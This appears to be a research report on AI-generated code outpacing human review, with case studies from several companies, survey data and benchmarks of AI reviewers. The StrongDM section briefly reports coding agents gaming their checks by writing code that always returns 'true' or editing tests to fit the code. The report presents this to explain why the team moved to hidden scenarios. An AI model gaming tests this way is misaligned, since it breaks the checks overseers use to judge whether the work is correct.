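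People who miss a meeting are less able to object when its notes are wrong. In an interview analysed by Van Nuenen and colleagues, a project lead at a software company said that coworkers took less part in meetings, or skipped them, because AI would supply the notes. The notes sometimes left out who had agreed to do what, or listed passing remarks as tasks.

People can also stop objecting because they no longer think there is anyone to persuade. The owner of a small handyman business realised that the company's graphic designer was using AI for her work and, in the owner's view, no longer thinking much about the projects. The owner did not mention raising this with her, but began writing requests as if prompting the AI directly and wondered whether to "skip the middleman".

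## Cases of review replaced, kept or restored

Some software organisations have removed human reviewers from part of their work, while others have kept or tightened review. The evidence ranges from years of one company's logs to leaked documents that the company involved disputes.

| Organisation | What it asked for | Human review | Reported outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized software company | Twice as many merged pull requests per engineer | Fell from 89% to 68% of pull requests | Output doubled, reverts steady | Company logs, analysed by outside researchers |
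| StrongDM's AI team | Code that people neither write nor review | None | No defect figures | The team's own account |
| Meta | Faster review of a growing backlog | Waived for some low-risk changes | Fewer reverts and incidents, but among safer changes | The company's own study |
| Amazon's online shop | Weekly AI use by 80% of developers | Tightened, according to reports that Amazon disputes | Four serious incidents in a week | Leaked documents and company statements |

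### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a company that sells customer-support software emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* tracks the results using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

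The engineers reached the target or came close. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. They don't seem to have gamed the count. Splitting changes into more pull requests would have made each one smaller, but the median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain that the researchers linked to AI use. These checks don't show whether the added code was worth having.

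Review changed a great deal over the same period.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | 19% | 84% |

Newman and colleagues overstate the change when they cite this company as one where AI review largely replaced human review. The shares of pull requests that people reviewed and commented on fell, but there were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 before the target. On that scale, the number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. Human reviewers were therefore doing more than before, but the number of pull requests that no colleague looked at rose from 11 to about 99.

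The number of reviewers grew by only half, which doubled the load on each. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. It seems unlikely that they read all the additional ones carefully.

In 2025 the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests came to take more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. The delay then shrank because the company had begun sending more changes around reviewers, including through automatic approval, not because reviewers had caught up. Among pull requests that a person did comment on, the cutoff for the slowest tenth peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume. A manager watching only the overall figure would have missed this remaining delay.

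There was no obvious damage to code quality afterwards. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These coarse measures rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

This is the best-documented case of an output target coinciding with reduced human review, but it is much harder to show that the target caused the reduction. If engineers had neglected reviewing to meet the target, output should have jumped when the chief technology officer announced it. Output rose by only about 10% then, and most of the later gain came as individual developers adopted AI and used it more. This suggests that the volume of output was the main strain on reviewers.

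The target could still have mattered in two ways. Its announcement set off a wave of AI adoption, which produced the volume, and the public deadline for merged pull requests gave the company an obvious reason to let changes bypass a slow queue. Without a similar company that had the volume but no target, nobody can say how much either contributed, and the researchers only describe the review trends. Review did not decline in this way at the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data. This company's target might explain the difference, but so might its unlimited AI budget or its unusually large number of new projects.

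The company did not review AI-written code more lightly than other code. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments after the target, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

### StrongDM's ban on human review

At StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to companies' systems, one small team has abolished code review on principle. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) lists the team's rules, which include "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. He also suggests a usage metric, by which a team has room for improvement if it has spent less than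 $1,000 on tokens per engineer that day.

McCarthy's reason is that models had crossed a threshold. Agents that worked repeatedly on the same code used to accumulate mistakes until the product failed. He writes that long runs began to "compound correctness rather than error" with a revised version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in October 2024.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a program has 100 faults, and each pass by an agent removes a fifth of them and adds 5 new ones. The total falls to 85 after one pass and 73 after two, and settles at 25, where the agent adds as many faults as it removes. An agent that added 30 per pass would instead drive the total up towards 150. In this model, more passes by a good agent are a cheaper substitute for a human reader, but the total levels off well above zero, and higher still if the agent never notices some kinds of fault.

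The code's correctness then depends on how the agent gets feedback on its errors. Ordinary tests proved inadequate for the team early on, because an agent that only has to pass a narrow test can write code that always returns "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to fit the code.

The team replaced tests with what it calls scenarios, which describe something a user does from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the code, much as a teacher keeps exam questions from students. Much of the team's software uses AI and doesn't behave identically each time, so a pass or fail result was no longer enough. The team instead estimates "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, often using a language model as the judge.

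Running thousands of scenarios an hour against real outside services would hit usage limits and cost money, so the team had agents build working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google products. It calls these imitations the Digital Twin Universe. The team can also make them fail in ways that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real services.

People still check the work, but StrongDM says they do so beforehand, by defining what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. For the payment code that retries after a failure, an imitation payment service that charges the card and then reports an error would expose the double charge more reliably than a tired reviewer. But somebody has to know that payment services can behave like this, build the behavior into the imitation and write a scenario that uses it. If nobody does, the code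 can score 100% and still charge customers twice. StrongDM's method also removes the review in which someone who knew about double charges could have pointed out the problem.

There is little evidence that StrongDM's system works. McCarthy gives no figures for defects, outages or security faults. The software developer Willison (2026) saw a demonstration, which confirms that the system exists but can't show how its code holds up over years of use. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that legal frameworks rest on the assumption that somebody looked at the work, and that if StrongDM's software harms a customer, it will be difficult to trace the fault to a responsible person. That would be a problem even if the code had fewer faults than a human team's.

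StrongDM's leaders openly ended review because they thought they had something better, so the case doesn't support the idea that metrics weaken checking without anyone noticing. The token target encourages more use of agents, but the team had already decided in its first hour not to work on the code by hand.

Newman and colleagues say that OpenAI and StrongDM have built software with little or no human involvement. One such project would not mean that OpenAI handles all its code this way. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code also does not show whether anyone reviewed that code, or who did.

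### Meta's low-risk changes

Meta uses a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to select code changes that can skip human review and send the rest to human reviewers. "Diff" is Meta's name for a pull request. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by RADAR's builders, describes the system.

They built it because reviewers were falling behind. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review. In a year, significant lines per diff merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe roughly the same diffs, each developer was producing about three times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents.

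RADAR first excludes certain diffs, such as those touching open-source code or code subject to the US law on financial reporting. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely a diff is to cause a failure in the live service and ranks diffs by that risk. A threshold of 5% admits only the safest 5% of diffs, while a threshold of 50% admits the safer half.

In an example Adams and colleagues give of the model's accuracy, the riskiest 10% of diffs contain 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 diffs in 1,000 caused an incident, the model would flag 100 diffs, including 6 of those 10. A flagged diff would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. The model is clearly useful, although it would leave 4 of the 10 unflagged.

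Next, a language model reads the code and classifies each change as safe, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, or risky, such as security holes or major restructuring. It accepts a diff only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The remaining checks depend on where the diff came from.

| Source of the diff | Main checks | Human review |
|---|---|---|
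| A fixed rule applied across the code | People approve the rule once | None for individual diffs |
| A bulk code change written by AI | Risk score and AI review | None if it passes |
| A standard task given to Meta's coding agent | Risk score, AI review, and no incidents from that task in 60 days | None if it passes |
| An engineer | Author's role and experience, AI review, and a risk score in the safest 5% by default | After merging, or none if it passes stricter checks |

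Meta also limits how many diffs can go through in a day for the agent's standard tasks. Approved diffs from AI systems wait before merging, and a person can still reject them during that time. Departments can set their own thresholds. One effectively stopped using the risk score for diffs from automated systems and relies on the AI reviewer.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. The median diff it reviewed spent 35% less time in review than the median diff reviewed by people. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a diff fell "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a fall of 70% or 77%.

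Diffs that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the rate of production incidents. But Meta had chosen them for being safe, so the comparison doesn't show that RADAR's review caused the lower rates. The rates also cover all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge.

According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That fits the old finding that reviewers mostly comment on things other than defects, but experts who know how an incident happened may misjudge what a reviewer would have noticed beforehand. Meta could test whether human review helps by sending a random sample of eligible diffs to human reviewers anyway.

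Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest quarter of diffs to the safer half, and the approval rate afterwards was about 60%. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not get worse, but they don't publish the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, so readers can't check how much the company gained or risked by the change.

The main benefit Adams and colleagues claim for RADAR is that it frees people to examine riskier changes, but they did not measure whether reviewers spent the time that way. They mention an analysis of how knowledge spreads through review and call the trade-off favourable so far, but do not give the results of the analysis. They warn that the balance could shift as the system covers more diffs. Reviewers learn very little from bulk deletions of unused code, so Meta has probably given up little learning so far.

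The study attributes the pressure on review to the volume of code and does not examine incentives. Meta began judging employees on AI-driven impact in 2026, which may have encouraged some of that volume, but the study does not connect the two. It documents a company deliberately replacing human review, with written limits on where this may happen, rather than reviewers who gradually stop reading the code because nobody rewards them for it.

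### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. During one that lasted six hours, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. The Financial Times obtained internal documents about a meeting on the failures. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing conclusion, or someone may have checked the conclusion and found it wrong.

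The Financial Times also reported that Amazon would tighten review by requiring more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). The reported rule came from an email by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who later complained about inflated token use. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement.

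Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed its own systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have. It denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

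Other leaked documents suggest that Amazon tightened its controls more broadly. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" in which Amazon asked engineers to document changes before deployment and introduced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports a note in which Treadwell conceded that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

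These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon could have slowed every change to its critical systems without making a special rule for engineers who use AI. Treadwell may also have proposed a senior sign-off rule that the company never adopted. It is reasonable to believe that Amazon added checks for a time, but the sign-off rule is not an established fact.

Amazon does confirm adding a human check after a separate interruption at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, which press reports had linked to its AI tool Kiro. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause trouble with any developer tool, and says its safeguards now include "mandatory peer review for production access". That safeguard concerns access to live systems, so it doesn't show that anyone reads code more carefully.

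None of these reports describes a reviewer who approved a bad change because of Amazon's target for weekly AI use or its token ranking. Roytburg also notes that Amazon had laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October and another 16,000 in January, so a shortage of people who knew the systems is at least as plausible an explanation for the outages as the target or the ranking.

In the wiki incident, somebody relied on AI output without verifying it. A colleague who knew the wiki was out of date might have prevented the incident. According to Amazon, no AI-written code was involved, so a stricter rule for reviewing such code would have made no difference.

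Amazon continued to encourage the use of AI after the outages. In October, Terkowitz urged engineers who were not yet using it in their daily work to start "as soon as possible".

### Rules that require a human reviewer

According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian and OWASP require human review of every pull request, both for security and so that a human takes responsibility. Debian is a volunteer project that maintains a widely used version of the Linux operating system, and OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security.

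The argument from responsibility would still apply if an AI reviewer caught twice as many faults as a person, because a project might want a person who can answer for a change and lose colleagues' trust over it. Stanford Law School's objection to StrongDM is similar. The security argument, however, weakens if AI reviewers become better than people at spotting security holes.

Debian can refuse a contribution, while companies are free to ignore OWASP's guidance, which is published as a "cheat sheet". Neither is a good test of the effects of productivity metrics. Debian's volunteers, for instance, have no employer there to set them a quota.

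A rule that requires human approval can also be satisfied without careful reading. Every silent approval at the company that set out to double its output would meet it.

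## Ways to protect checking, and their limits

Companies have tried other ways to protect checking besides requiring human approval. Newman and colleagues surveyed about 640 developers on which remedies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
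| Authors explain the intent behind a change | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
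| Meetings or messages about how to review | 22% | 3% |

Developers chose only from remedies they had come across, so rare ones could not score highly. Few had seen training sessions, but most of those who had seen them ranked them in their top two. But anyone who knew only two remedies would have picked both. The survey measured only what developers found helpful, and nobody tested whether these remedies help reviewers catch more errors.

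### Fewer and better-prepared changes

The two most popular remedies give work back to the author. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues about asking everyone to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, then running it again to see who had done so. The author can fix a small fault with the least effort and may learn from fixing it, but won't learn by passing the review agent's comments straight to a coding agent.

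A randomised trial at Meta supports having code authors, rather than reviewers, check AI-written patches. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that turned reviewers' comments into patches. When reviewers could see the patches, reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. Meta then collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen but left them open for the author, and the slowdown disappeared. The trial measured time, not errors, so it doesn't show whether authors checked the patches as well as reviewers had.

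A stated intent gives the reviewer something to test. If the author of the payment retry code writes that retrying is safe because the payment company rejects duplicate charges, a reviewer can look that up. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that agents weigh alternatives as they work, but tools usually discard this reasoning. He would save it with the pull request and refuse to review any change that arrives without a stated purpose, test results and proof that someone ran it.

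A stated purpose works best when authors have to write it themselves, because an agent can write a convincing one too. Written knowledge about the code can also backfire. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees found that agents sometimes followed documented decisions more strictly than anyone had intended.

The evidence for limits on size is weaker than their popularity among engineers suggests. *Debunking the Myths of Code Velocity*, a summary of earlier research, found no evidence that teams accept and merge small changes faster. Jellyfish, however, reports that after it turned on AI review for 18 of its own engineers in June 2025, they opened twice as many pull requests, which were 82% smaller, and bugs per developer fell from 2.7 to 2.2.

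Jellyfish gives the average pull request size as 1,481 lines before and 268 after, but it gives the same two numbers when it compares the 18 engineers with 54 colleagues in 2026, so it is unclear which comparison produced them. If they describe the change over time, each engineer's total code fell by more than 60%. Bugs across the group fell from about 49 to 40, which could easily be chance. The engineers with AI review also had longer cycle times in 2026, a median of 17.8 hours against 5.5, and Jellyfish thinks their extra pull requests were competing for human reviewers.

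An agent can also easily meet a size limit without helping the reviewer, by splitting one large change into five that make sense only together. The reviewer then has to reassemble them.

### Time, a named role and credit

The manager who wrote the LeadDev account responded to the three resignations by creating a rotating "AI Quality Gate" role. Each sprint plan names someone to check AI output. Under this system, the three days the engineer spent stopping the authentication flow would have been planned work. The manager says the role changed how the team talked about checking, but gives no figures for errors, workload or resignations afterwards.

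The software company Honeycomb noticed in its own teams that when one person began producing pull requests and another began reviewing them, they tended to stay in those roles. The reviewer had no time to produce anything, and the producer started new tasks while waiting for reviews. Rotating the reviewer breaks this pattern, but it also sends changes to people who don't know the code, and colleagues may check their own work less because someone else now has the job of reviewing it.

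At Meta, Rigby, Rogers and Suskin tested a tool meant to spread the reviewing load by suggesting less busy reviewers to 28,000 people who had written code changes. Authors accepted a less busy reviewer who had reasonable expertise, but they often passed over the tool's first suggestion. The time reviewers spent on each review did not change.

Reserved hours are easy to arrange but can be canceled before a deadline just as easily, which is how the capability trap begins. They also help only if managers expect less output from reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, more respondents had seen companies assign extra people or hours to reviewing than had seen managers encourage it, but fewer rated the extra people or hours among the most helpful measures. Encouragement may matter more because it reassures engineers that reviewing won't count against them.

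For the same reason, Newman and colleagues recommend citing reviews in performance evaluations. A promotion committee could do this without a number by asking a candidate for three reviews that changed what the team did, reading them, and talking to the authors. This would favour reviewers who catch dramatic problems over those who read steadily, but a committee that looks only at finished features would see neither kind of work.

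People who object need power over the decision as well as encouragement. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes a designer who learned that one of her company's clients was involved in harming migrant families. She and a colleague drafted a letter against helping the client. A senior executive basically replied "do your job", and the company hired a contractor to do the work. Wong concludes that helping individuals spot problems achieves little if they have no power over the decision, and suggests redesigning the company's processes instead. Letting reviewers block a merge is one process that gives them such power. A company could strengthen it by requiring anyone who overrides a block to sign their name and give a reason, though nobody seems to have tested whether this leads to more objections.

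### Planted errors

A company can count escaped defects, meaning faults that users or later tests find after a merge. It can also count how much merged code engineers rewrite within a few weeks. Both counts are useful, but engineers may rewrite code because plans changed, and neither count shows what share of the errors reviewers caught.

Airports have the same difficulty, because they can't count the weapons that screeners miss. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something. They learn at once whether the item was planted, and if it was, they examine the bag again without it.

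In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted items also caught more of the real items that testers tried to smuggle through. But they caught a larger share of the planted items, some of which look artificial, than of the real ones. The detection rate for planted items is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

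A software company could do something similar with a tool that adds a fault to a small share of pull requests, records whether the reviewer objects, then reveals the fault and removes it before the merge. The removal has to be foolproof, because a planted security hole that reached users would be worse than most of the errors the exercise was meant to measure.

Suppose a team catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Its detection rate, *p*, is 70%, but 20 is a small number, *n*, and luck plays a large part. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs between

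[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 14 out of 20, this gives 48% to 85%. The team might be missing half of the errors or one in seven. If it caught 140 out of 200, the interval would be 63% to 76%.

The catch rate for planted errors can be used to estimate how many real errors were missed. If the same team caught 35 real errors in a month, and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, a 70% catch rate means there were about 50 in total and the team missed 15. If the rate is anywhere from 48% to 85%, the team could have missed between 6 and 38.

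Judging individuals takes many more planted errors. Psychologists call a score reliable to the extent that differences in it reflect real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for the individual they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A formula that fitted their data well predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

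*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A test with 20 errors is a fifth as long as one with 100, so *k* is 0.2 and the reliability is about 0.32. If code reviewers vary as much as screeners do, roughly two thirds of the variation in their scores would be noise, which is too much to justify withholding anyone's bonus.

A company also learns less from several planted errors in the same change than from the same number spread over different changes. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, compared AI reviews of 24 planted errors. Two passes found 22 and a single pass found 14, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Kwon allowed for related cases.

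The planted errors must also be realistic. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), one AI reviewer found a planted bug in all five attempts, but in only two of five once the experimenters removed an unused line that hinted at it. Human reviewers would learn such hints too. At the airport, screeners detected planted items more often over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or just familiar with the images.

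### What happens when the remedies become targets

By Goodhart's law, measures of checking can stop working just as measures of output do.

| Measure | How to improve it without checking better |
|---|---|
| Comments per review | Comment on names and spacing |
| Time to approval | Approve without reading |
| Time spent viewing a change | Leave the page open |
| Defects prevented | Log every small correction as a defect |
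| Written reasons for approving | Have AI write them |
| Planted errors caught | Object to everything |

The last of these is the easiest to prevent, because a company can also count objections to sound code. For the others, it helps to track two measures that move in opposite directions when people cheat. Meta (2022) did this when it tried to shorten its slower code reviews. It expected that a speed target might encourage rubber-stamping, so it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change. If reviews got faster and Eyeball Time fell, people were probably approving changes without reading them, but a team that read faster because its changes had become clearer would produce the same pattern, so somebody still has to look at the reviews.

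With Eyeball Time, the company also knows how long each engineer looks at a screen. Star and Strauss warned in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that making work visible opens it to surveillance as well as recognition. The nurses who catalogued their work faced this trade-off, and code reviewers would too. An engineer may want credit for an afternoon of careful reading but not want a manager to see a log of every pause. The Meta employees who sued over layoffs allege that Meta used this kind of activity data to help decide whom to dismiss.

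Measuring how well people check can lead to rewards or penalties for them, as it has at some airports. European rules also require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold. Screeners at least know they are being measured and find out immediately how they did.

Reporting results by team would avoid much of the danger. It would also be more reliable, since few individual reviewers would ever see enough planted errors for a fair score. But reviewers get no individual credit from a team figure, so it can't replace a manager or committee that reads the reviews.

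### AI review as a substitute

Most developers who use AI to review code say it helps. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, 4% said it had made it worse, and 68% said it made them faster. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than people who didn't, possibly because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Low adoption can't explain the result, since 82% of the developers surveyed had used AI for reviewing.

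Developers also had doubts about relying on AI review. At least half the time, 54% found that AI comments had missed important issues, and 46% worried that their own review was insufficient because they had relied on AI. Developers suggested helpful strategies for most of the problems with AI review, such as giving it team-specific instructions, but none for overreliance.

AI review may also make engineers feel less answerable to each other. Newman and colleagues cite research by Alami, Jensen and Ernst, who found that AI review weakens a team's shared accountability, partly because the reviewing isn't reciprocal.

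In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested what AI review catches. They gave three of Anthropic's Claude models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a later recheck classed 55 as wrong. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings.

| Model and effort | Wrong changes accepted, of 55 | Correct changes rejected, of 35 |
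|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 |

The models raised few false alarms, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. If one change in six is wrong, review by Opus at high effort would increase the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%, for about 12 cents a review. That is good value, but it does not justify ending human checks.

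The 45% may be too harsh. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have specified the behaviour that the strict test checked, so accepting them could have been reasonable. Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes during training, which would not happen with a company's private code.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into major projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They asked eight models to review the changes without any hint of what was wrong, and gave credit only when a model explained the cause of the flaw. The best model, Grok 4.6, found 78% of the flaws, and the weakest found 33%.

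The projects had merged all of these changes, so any checking they did at the time had let the flaws through. A model that finds three quarters of them would have been well worth running. This doesn't show that it is better than human reviewers, because the sample leaves out every flaw that people caught before the merge. The study also didn't measure how many of the models' other warnings were false, and the best models listed the real flaw first only about half the time.

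In 68% of the misses, the model pointed to a file containing the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A person who followed up the warning might find the real problem, or might fix only the imaginary one. Models found about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three quarters of the memory-handling errors.

Adding more models helps only up to a point. The best three together found about nine in ten of the 265 flaws, but 23 were missed by all eight. If the models' misses had been unrelated, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would have been about one in 5,000, and almost no flaws would have escaped, so some are evidently hard for every current model. Running the same model again may help even less. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, the verdict was the same every time, although 20 reviews are too few to rule out occasional changes.

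Some of these shared misses occur because the code doesn't contain the knowledge needed to catch the error. In one experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a program broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. The rule appears in published guidelines, but none of the four models detected the error in any of five attempts. A hospital billing clerk might have spotted it immediately. Giving models such rules in writing should help, which supports the third remedy in the survey.

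### The case for less human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most changes. He points out that human reviewers rarely caught deep errors even before AI, and that they are poorly suited to finding subtle ones in hundreds of lines of plausible code. If they approve a change because it looks right and the tests pass, the review delays the change and provides only the appearance of safety. A model applies the same scrutiny at any hour. He proposes that independent agents review ordinary changes, and that people review only high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

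Some evidence from other fields supports this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers, and several were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper. One thought a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find the problem the AI had identified. Models are also improving quickly. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor had missed and missed only four that the older model had found.

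Monperrus's argument depends on what people catch after AI and tests have done their work. Suppose *N* changes contain *E* errors, AI and tests catch a share *a* of them, and reviewers spend *t* hours on each change and catch a share *h* of what is left. Each error that people catch then costs

*Nt* / [*E*(1 − *a*)*h*] hours.

The table uses an invented example of 1,000 changes with 50 errors, in which each review takes half an hour and reviewers catch 30% of the remaining errors. It also shows the result of reviewing only the riskiest tenth of the changes, assuming that tenth contains 60% of the remaining errors. Meta's risk model was about that good at identifying changes that cause incidents.

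| People review | AI and tests catch 60% | AI and tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 83 hours per error caught | 333 hours per error caught |
| The riskiest tenth | 14 hours per error caught | 56 hours per error caught |

If a typical error takes 40 hours to fix, having people review every change takes more time than it saves in both columns, and with very good AI review, even reviewing only the riskiest tenth isn't worthwhile. If a typical error causes an outage that uses up 500 hours, reviewing every change saves time overall in both columns. So a company can accept that AI review is good and still need people to review its payment code.

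According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), people reviewing AI-written code currently spread their effort without regard to risk. Osmani suggests that a change to a settings file might need only an automatic check and a glance, while a change to payments should get tests, a security check, and review by two different AIs and a person who owns that system. Matching review to risk could protect checking better than requiring approval for every change, because people would have time to review the riskier changes. It fails when someone misjudges the risk, as can happen with small settings changes that cause serious outages.

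The calculation also treats review only as a search for errors. Monperrus thinks agents can explain code on demand, but he accepts that teams may lose the informal conversations through which engineers learn from one another. To replace them, he proposes structured mentoring and pair programming, in which two people work on the same code. Both take time as well, and companies already tend to leave such work out of their plans. A company that counts the hours it saves on review but sets none aside for mentoring has not really followed his advice.

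### What a company would need to measure

To decide how much human review to keep, a company would have to estimate *h*, the share of errors missed by AI that its human reviewers catch. It could plant errors that its AI reviewer is known to miss and count how many its human reviewers find. Measuring how well people review on their own is less useful, because they may be good at finding the same errors that AI finds.

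A company would need to plant about 290 errors for each group of reviewers to have an 80% chance of telling apart a group that catches 20% of them from one that catches 30%. A large company could do that in a few months, but a small one would have to rely on results from elsewhere.

A company can estimate *a* with less effort by having its AI reviewer examine changes that later caused incidents, as first submitted, much as Yang and colleagues did. It could also have people review a random sample of exempt changes, the same test that Meta could run, to see whether human review still adds anything.

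None of this would detect a loss of knowledge. Newman and colleagues suggest detecting it by measuring how many people are familiar with each part of the code. A company could estimate this roughly from activity logs, or more accurately by asking two engineers, separately, to explain what a critical piece of code does and how it might fail.
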